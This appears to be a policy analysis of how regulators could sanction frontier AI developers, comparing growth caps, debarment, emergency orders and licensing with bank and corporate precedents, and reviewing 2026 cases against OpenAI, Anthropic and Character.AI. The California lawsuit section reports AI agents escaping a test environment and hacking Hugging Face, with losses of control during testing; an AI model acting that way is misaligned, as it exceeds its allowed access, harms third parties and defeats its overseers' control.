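A growth cap would cost a frontier developer more than a bank, because the developer is growing faster. Suppose the hypothetical developer is selling at a rate of $70 billion a year, that this rate would rise steadily by $70 billion each year without a cap, and that 40% of the extra sales would be profit. A one-year cap would cost it $35 billion in sales and $14 billion in profit. A two-year cap would cost four times as much, because the gap between capped and uncapped sales keeps widening. With a 25% chance of a sanction, a cap would have to last about 18 months to cancel the $8 billion gain from skipping the test. If the developer were growing a tenth as fast, the cap would have to last nearly five years.

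To enforce a growth cap, the regulator would need something to measure. Banks already report their assets every quarter under common accounting rules. The nearest equivalent for AI training is the number of arithmetic operations used, which a regulator could check against the records of data centres and cloud companies. The regulator would need a rule on which operations to count. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a frontier model counts later fine-tuning and other substantial modifications together with the original training run. Counting this way would stop a developer from splitting one large run into several small ones. The cap would also have to cover affiliates and rented computers.

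Even a well-measured cap on training would weaken over time. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of ability each year, then after two years a developer under a fixed cap could train a model that would originally have needed four times the cap. The regulator would have to lower the cap regularly, based on guesses about how fast the methods were improving.

A cap on deployment, such as a daily limit on how much text a developer's models can produce for customers, has a different flaw. The developer could raise prices, drop its least profitable customers, and use the idle chips to train its next model sooner, which may be the opposite of what the regulator intended. A cap on the developer's total computing power would prevent that, but it would need exceptions for safety testing and for fixing security holes.

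The OCC's restriction on new products is a better model for penalizing a skipped test than a limit on size. A regulator could forbid the developer to release any new model without approval until it had fixed its testing. This restriction would not require measuring computing power, would apply directly to the conduct that went wrong, and would let existing customers keep their service. The order should state exactly what counts as fixing the testing. Wells Fargo and the Federal Reserve spent months settling what it meant to "adopt and implement" a remedy.

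### Debarment and the suppliers nobody excludes

In November 2012, two weeks after BP agreed to plead guilty over the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the Environmental Protection Agency suspended it from new federal contracts, citing a "lack of business integrity". BP also could not obtain new drilling leases in the Gulf of Mexico. It kept its existing leases and contracts, including large ones to supply fuel to the military. The agency lifted the suspension in March 2014, after BP accepted five years of independent checks on its safety, ethics and governance. Within days BP was bidding successfully for new leases in the Gulf.

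Under American rules, debarment is meant to protect the government from unreliable suppliers, not to punish them. It usually lasts no more than three years, and an agency can make exceptions for compelling reasons. Agencies exclude well over a thousand companies and people in a typical year, most of them small.

Governments are much more careful about excluding suppliers they need. The Air Force suspended three of Boeing's space businesses in 2003, after Boeing employees obtained thousands of pages of its rival Lockheed Martin's documents. Only those two companies could launch the heaviest military satellites. The Air Force moved several launches to Lockheed but granted Boeing waivers for others, and it ended the suspension after 20 months. Siemens paid American authorities $800 million over foreign bribery in 2008, and BAE Systems paid $400 million in a related kind of case in 2010, but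 both kept their federal contracts. The law professor Drury Stevenson and his co-author Nicholas Wagoner asked in a 2011 article whether such companies had become too big to debar.

Pfizer used a subsidiary to avoid exclusion from Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health insurance programmes. Federal law excludes any company convicted of health care fraud from both, which would ruin a large drug maker. In 2009 Pfizer agreed to pay $2.3 billion for promoting the painkiller Bextra and other drugs for unapproved uses, but the guilty plea came from Pharmacia & Upjohn Company Inc., a shell several layers down in its corporate structure. CNN reported in 2010 that the shell had never sold a pill, and that it was created on the day in 2007 when lawyers agreed it would plead guilty in an earlier case. The government excluded the shell, and Pfizer kept selling to both programmes. Prosecutors told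 CNN they had feared that excluding Pfizer would harm patients and the company's employees.

Debarment would be a weak threat to most AI developers even if the government were willing to impose it. If the hypothetical developer earned $2 billion a year from government contracts at a 40% profit margin, a three-year debarment would cost it $2.4 billion. A 25% chance of debarment would therefore be an expected loss of $600 million, far below the $8 billion gain. The laboratory participants described earlier treated exclusion much like a fine of the same cost, so the developer probably would too. The loss would be much larger if the government also barred its other contractors from using the developer's models.

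### Making the threat believable

The outcome of each of these cases depended on whether the government could bear the consequences of its own sanction. Developers know that few companies can supply a frontier model, and that hospitals, banks and government offices that have built their work around one cannot replace it quickly. If developers think they have a 25% chance of being caught, and that a regulator who catches them has only a 2% chance of revoking their licence, the overall probability of revocation is 0.5%, a quarter of what is needed to deter the $8 billion breach.

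Bank regulators have partly solved the problem of closing a firm without cutting off its customers. When a bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation usually finds another bank to take over its accounts within days. An AI law could require a developer to keep its previous, properly tested model ready to run. A regulator could then withdraw a newer model that hasn't been properly tested and leave customers with a slightly worse one. The law could also require a plan for another company to run a developer's existing models if the developer lost its licence altogether.

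Rivals also take over the penalised firm's business. Wells Fargo lost 2.2% of all American bank deposits because of the cap, according to research by Siddharth Vij that Muccigrosso cites. It held on to households and gave up larger corporate accounts, many of them to regional banks. Corporate deposits of this size often exceed the insured limit, and customers withdraw them quickly in a panic, so the cap may have moved some risk to banks less able to bear it. If a regulator suspended the most careful frontier developer over a single breach, that developer's customers might move to a less careful rival or a foreign one. Suspension reduces risk only if the dangerous capability is not on sale elsewhere. If it is, the regulator needs to apply the same rule to every developer selling in its market.

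Legislators can try to make the threat credible by having a conviction or a missed deadline trigger the sanction automatically. The Pfizer and TD cases suggest that officials then use their discretion earlier, when they choose which charge to bring and which company to charge. Companies also adapt to fixed rules. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The Trouble With Bright Lines in Financial Regulation* argues that banks stay just below size thresholds or restructure to avoid them, and lobby to move them. An automatic trigger works better when the sanction is mild enough for officials to accept, such as a ban on new releases until the developer files the missing test results.

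Partial restrictions are more believable because they do less damage to bystanders. Regulators can also make exceptions to them without abandoning the sanction. When the pandemic began, Wells Fargo calculated that it could arrange only $10 billion of emergency loans to small businesses before reaching its cap. The Federal Reserve excluded those loans from the cap and otherwise kept it in place. But a company can rearrange its business around a narrow restriction, as TD did with its assets.

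TD's order combines a partial restriction with staged escalation, which is probably the best pattern for AI. The first stage hurts the bank immediately but does not threaten its survival. Each further stage is only a little harsher, so the OCC does not have to choose between doing nothing and destroying the bank. For a developer, the stages might run from approval of each new release, to a ban on new releases, to withdrawal of the untested model, to loss of its licence. Regulators would have to move through them in weeks, because a seven-year process would outlast many generations of models. They would also need the power to skip stages when a model was dangerous.

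Some lawyers worry about open-ended sanctions. American Banker's *TD Bank settlement shows that asset caps are here to stay* quotes David Zaring of the Wharton School, who would prefer a cap that expires unless the regulator renews it. He accepts that an indefinite cap pressures a bank effectively, but thinks it also hurts people who had little to do with the misconduct.

### Existing and proposed powers over AI models

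Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can open a "structured dialogue" first, and if the provider offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, it can make them binding and close the matter. The power has no fixed time limit, but it covers only the European market, so a developer could withdraw a model there and keep selling it elsewhere.

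Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, would go further because they could stop a model's development and internal use as well as its release. The 45-day provisional order would normally follow notice and a chance to fix the problem. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. The Secretary could renew the 90-day final order without limit by making a new finding each time. This is close to Zaring's suggestion.

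The bill addresses several of the evasions described above. An order would bind the developer's affiliates and successors, so the developer could not avoid it with a Pfizer-style shell company. It would also cover modified versions of the model, and any model developed after the order that was trained "in substantial part" on the suspended model's outputs, weights or internal representations. A developer that expected an order could train a successor model before it was issued, but the Secretary could then add that model to the order by name. An order could also apply only to certain users or uses, or only where a specified safeguard was missing.

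An order requires an imminent catastrophic risk, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the risk had gone. The power can therefore stop dangerous models, but it does little to deter developers from skipping tests. The law would still need a separate sanction for skipped tests.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico obtained in October 2026, would leave the decision to a judge. Independent evaluators would report a dangerous model to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and the department would present the evidence to a federal court in Washington, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Under the Senate draft mentioned earlier, companies could challenge a blocked release in court. Stan reported in September that the Senate draft's negotiators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, had not settled how much power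 the government would have.

| | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | European Commission | Secretary of Commerce | Federal judge |
| Ground | Measure must be necessary and appropriate | Imminent catastrophic risk | Risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage |
| What it can stop | Sale in the EU | Development, release and internal use | Release |
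| Status | Enforceable since August 2026 | Pending | Unpublished draft |

### Licensing and the power to block training

None of these texts requires a developer to hold a licence, so regulators have none to revoke. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed in May 2023 that a new American agency should license the most capable models and have the power to revoke those licences. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published an outline of a licensing system that September, but Congress has not adopted one.

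A licence keeps a model off the market until the developer files its test results, whereas an emergency power leaves it on sale until an official acts. Licensing would therefore make it nearly impossible to skip a test openly. With detection close to certain, the fine needed to deter a breach worth $8 billion to the developer would fall from $32 billion to about $8 billion. The regulator would still need inspectors, because a developer could falsify the results or use the model internally before applying.

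In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the government be able to block risky training runs. He would also require outside testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Blocking a run before it starts would prevent the model from escaping control or being stolen during development, which a power to block releases cannot do.

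It would also lead to more mistakes, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. A regulator could reduce them by letting the run begin and requiring tests at fixed points. Mistakes are expensive in either case. If the hypothetical developer's model earned $750 million in profit a month, a wrongful provisional order followed by one final order under the FRONTIER Act could cost it about $3.4 billion, and the bill's section on emergency orders provides no compensation. A court can reverse the order, but Andersen's clients did not come back when the Supreme Court reversed its conviction. Short orders and early hearings therefore matter more here than for fines, which a government can refund.

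Another objection is that large developers would use licensing to keep out competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Established developers can afford the tests and would help to write them, while a new company might run out of money waiting for approval. Exempting smaller developers would help, though companies could then lobby over the threshold. The FRONTIER Act lets an official in the Commerce Department raise its thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so lobbying could exempt more companies, and only Congress could bring smaller ones in. The capture argument is weaker against a power to block a particular model, because that power would mostly affect established developers.

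The power to stop one company's product is also easy to abuse. An order under the FRONTIER Act could restrict use "by or with respect to particular persons". Officials might sensibly use this to cut off a hacking group, but they could also use it to favour a friendly customer. Any federal official, including the president, would have to follow the bill's procedure to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But the procedure would not bind an official who gave another reason, such as the supply-chain risk that the Pentagon cited against Anthropic (see "Sanctions and claims against AI developers so far"). Anthropic's draft would bar other agencies from suspending a model. Requiring a judge's decision beforehand is a stronger protection than a review afterwards, and it need not be slow, since American courts can issue temporary orders within hours in an emergency.

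## Sanctions and claims against AI developers so far

No regulator is known to have fined a frontier developer under an AI safety law. The sanctions AI companies have faced come from older laws on privacy, copyright, consumer protection and military procurement. There are few cases, and several are unfinished, but they show how AI companies respond, which evidence from paper mills and banks cannot show.

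### The SB 53 complaint against OpenAI

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which SB 53 requires it to publish and follow, dates from May 2026 and covers four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each risk, OpenAI said it would place each new model in one of three tiers, each with different safeguards.

In September the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times in 2026. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had assigned no tiers to any major model released since May, including GPT-6 Astra. It had assessed the models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says does not cover loss of control.

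OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It called the older policy the foundation of its safety work and said the newer framework explains how that work fits the legal requirements. It had described the two documents in much the same way when it published the framework. On that reading, the framework mostly describes what the company already does. That is hard to argue when the framework says the company will assign tiers, but no court has ruled on the argument.

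OpenAI had made a similar argument in February, after the Midas Project accused it of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards it had promised. OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods (Fortune, 2026). When a law enforces a company's own promises, the company has a reason to word them vaguely.

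Three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million. If OpenAI left out the tiers through carelessness, that penalty might be enough to make it publish them, since it had already done much of the testing. But if a high tier for loss of control would have required expensive safeguards, $3 million is trivial. In August, Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI as saying that stronger security for testing and training had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

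California does not appear to have taken any action under SB 53 over these allegations.

### California's lawsuit under older laws

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said the hack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold.

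California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, and that OpenAI had missed or ignored earlier signs that agents were escaping. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones.

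OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It said it had published technical and independent reports on the incidents and strengthened its safeguards.

The older laws could cost OpenAI far more than SB 53. California's unfair competition law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, but a court can count a separate violation for each misleading advertisement or customer. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations. If a court found that OpenAI had misled a million Californians about its safeguards, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. Nuisance law also lets courts make a company pay to remove a danger. In 2019 three paint makers settled a California nuisance case over lead paint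 for $305 million.

A company cannot budget for these sums as easily as for a capped fine, but nuisance law gives a careful developer little guidance on how secure a test environment must be. Disgorgement would also be hard to apply, because the models were experimental and had no sales, so the gain from loose testing was mostly faster research.

The state is already struggling to get evidence. It served a subpoena in late September, and according to the complaint, OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as an accusation of stonewalling. If the allegation is true, OpenAI may have thought disclosing 80 incidents was legally riskier than annoying the attorney general. A separate penalty for obstructing an investigation would make withholding evidence riskier.

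OpenAI had changed some of its conduct before California sued. It paused some internal work on Astra until it had better security controls. In August it also asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Embarrassment, fear of lawsuits and real alarm about its models could each explain these changes, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each one mattered. The request to strengthen SB 53 also fits the earlier model of a race, since a stricter law would bind OpenAI's rivals too.

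Florida sued in June over ChatGPT's safety and named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. It is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, plus damages and disgorgement, according to PPC Land (2026). At least eight states had sued over harm to ChatGPT's users by the time California filed its case. The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) announced that fifteen attorneys general had asked OpenAI to stop the tests behind the hack until it could show they were under control. The request is not legally binding, but a court order with the same terms would delay OpenAI's research, and the company could not pay to avoid it.

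### The first steps in Europe

The European Commission used its new powers over general-purpose models for the first time on 1 September 2026, when it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies. Mills reports that they covered safety, security and copyright. The requests do not accuse anyone of a breach, and Mills mentions no fines. They could still help the Commission detect breaches at little cost, because it can fine a company just for giving incomplete or misleading answers.

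At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority used privacy law to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later with clearer privacy information, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training.

The authority took far longer to issue a fine. In December 2024 it ordered OpenAI to pay €15 million for training on personal data without a proper legal basis, failing to report a data breach and having inadequate age checks. It also ordered a six-month publicity campaign about how ChatGPT uses data. OpenAI appealed, and a Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026.

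OpenAI had called the €15 million fine disproportionate because it was nearly 20 times what the company earned in Italy during the period concerned. But OpenAI used the data to train a model that it sold worldwide, and the fine equaled about a day and a half of its 2024 revenue. Even if the court had upheld the fine, it would hardly have affected a decision about training. The order to stop closed the whole Italian market to OpenAI at once and led to changes within a month. But those changes cost little, so the episode does not show that a national ban would make a developer retrain a model or delay an important release.

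### Anthropic's copyright settlement

The largest known payment in a case against a frontier developer came from a private lawsuit. Authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for downloading their books from pirate libraries. In June 2025, federal judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was fair use, as was scanning printed books that Anthropic had bought, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, and its chief executive had written that he wanted to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog".

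Anthropic's potential damages rose sharply when Alsup let the authors sue as a group. American law allows up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant wilfully infringes, whatever the actual loss, and the eventual settlement covered about 482,000 works. In September 2025, before a trial on damages, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work, without admitting wrongdoing.

| Yardstick | Amount | Settlement as a share of it |
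|---|---|---|
| Maximum damages for the works covered | $72 billion | 2% |
| Anthropic's valuation in September 2025 | $183 billion | 0.8% |
| Money it raised in that month's funding round | $13 billion | 12% |
| Its revenue in the third quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion | 107% |
| Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | 9% |

The settlement required Anthropic to destroy the files it had downloaded from the pirate libraries and any copies. It could keep its models and the books it had bought and scanned. The authors gave up only claims over past conduct, so Anthropic gained no licence for future training, and the authors can still sue over its models' output.

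Whether Anthropic came out ahead depends on how much it gained from the piracy. Seven million books at $30 each would have cost $210 million, about a seventh of the settlement. If that saving was the only gain, piracy was worth the risk financially only if the chance of such a settlement was below 14%. But Anthropic also got the books sooner. If that added just 1% to the company's value by September 2025, the gain was $1.8 billion, more than the settlement. No public evidence shows how much of the company's success depended on those files, so it is unclear whether Anthropic gained more than it paid.

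Delay made the settlement easier for Anthropic to pay. The company began downloading pirated books in 2021, when it had no product to sell, and agreed to pay in instalments until September 2027. At its latest revenue rate, it would take in enough to cover the last instalment of $450 million in less than three days.

Anthropic had started buying and scanning printed books in early 2024, before the authors sued, so the piracy did not end because of the settlement. The settlement may still have been a warning to other developers. Anthropic settled under the threat of damages charged for each work, which could have reached several times its cash, even though it had just raised $13 billion. Under safety laws, by contrast, a developer that skips one test commits one breach, however many people it puts at risk.

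### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI is the clearest case so far of an AI company that may be unable to pay the people it is accused of harming. The company, which let people talk to chatbots modelled on celebrities and fictional characters, had about 70 employees in 2025 and was not a frontier developer.

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.ai, alleging that its chatbot was responsible for the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. Other families alleged that the company's chatbots had exposed children to sexual content or encouraged self-harm and violence. The company added warnings and stopped open-ended chats for users under 18. In early 2026 it agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026).

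Character.ai filed for bankruptcy on 12 October with $50 million to $100 million in assets. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for what CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* describes as a permanent, non-exclusive licence to Character.ai's intellectual property. Disney had also hired some of Character.ai's staff, and Character.ai's former chief executive became Disney's chief technology officer. Character.ai hopes to sell the business by the end of the year and otherwise plans to close it.

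A bankruptcy filing normally halts private lawsuits against the company. Secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy are paid first, and families whose claims are unsecured share what is left with suppliers and other ordinary creditors. How much the families will receive is not yet known.

Most of Character.AI's value had left the company two years earlier. In August 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal that gave it a licence to the company's technology and brought the two founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, and some of their researchers back to Google. Much of the money went to Character.AI's shareholders. Sewell Setzer had died that February, but his mother did not sue until two months after the deal. If the company had kept 5% of the money, it would have had $135 million, more than its total assets at bankruptcy.

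There is no public evidence that the founders arranged the deal to escape these claims. Large technology companies made several similar deals at the time, mainly to hire scarce researchers without a full takeover. The result for claimants still matched the judgment-proof model, because the shareholders were paid before the losses arrived.

Bankruptcy law may not recover the payments to Character.AI's shareholders. A federal rule covers certain transfers that left a company unable to pay its debts, but only if they were made within two years before the bankruptcy filing, and Google's deal was announced two years and two months before it. State laws often cover four years, but creditors would have to show that the payments left the company insolvent or with too little capital, or that the company meant to cheat them. The families had a better option, which was to sue Google as well. Google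 took part in the settlements of early 2026, so at least those claimants did not have to rely on Character.AI's assets alone.

States can still influence what happens to the chatbot. On 14 October a large group of state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that any sale had to address child safety and privacy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that they want better age checks, limits on children's chats and a chance for users to delete their data before a sale. They reserved the right to object to a sale but have not yet objected. The states had been negotiating with the company before it filed for bankruptcy, and only Kentucky had sued it. A fine would now mostly reduce what is left for other creditors, while a condition on the sale would bind a buyer that has money and wants to keep the chatbot running.

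### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

Regulators usually avoid excluding large suppliers, but the Pentagon has used exclusion against Anthropic, a frontier developer that had broken no safety rule. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the government would not accept any such restrictions. In late February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage or spying.

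Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth initially threatened Anthropic with more than lost government sales. He announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, a ban that would have covered some of its largest customers and cloud suppliers. The formal designation was narrower and concerned the use of Claude in military contracts.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk under two separate laws. A federal court in California blocked one designation in March and found in August that it was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1 on 25 September. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November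 2026).

Anthropic's executives, who had an obvious reason to stress the damage, told the court in March that the designation could cut the company's 2026 revenue by several billion dollars and that worried customers were already delaying or changing deals. Anthropic's revenue then more than tripled between the first and third quarters of the year. It might have grown faster without the designation, and the California court had blocked part of the sanction, but exclusion did not cripple the company. Its Pentagon contract had been worth up to $200 million, about one day of revenue at its latest rate.

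Exclusion did not make Anthropic drop its two restrictions either, and the company in effect priced in the lost sales. Principle may have mattered more than money, and the dispute also won Anthropic public sympathy. Within days, Claude rose to the top of Apple's list of free apps in the United States. A developer excluded for hiding a dangerous test result could expect customers to react very differently, so this case probably understates how much debarment for a safety breach would hurt.

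The appeals court's reasoning makes the power to exclude companies easier to abuse. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A government could make the same argument about nearly any developer, because nearly all of them can change the models they run for customers. It could then exclude a company for refusing to remove a safeguard, even though safety penalties are meant to encourage safeguards.
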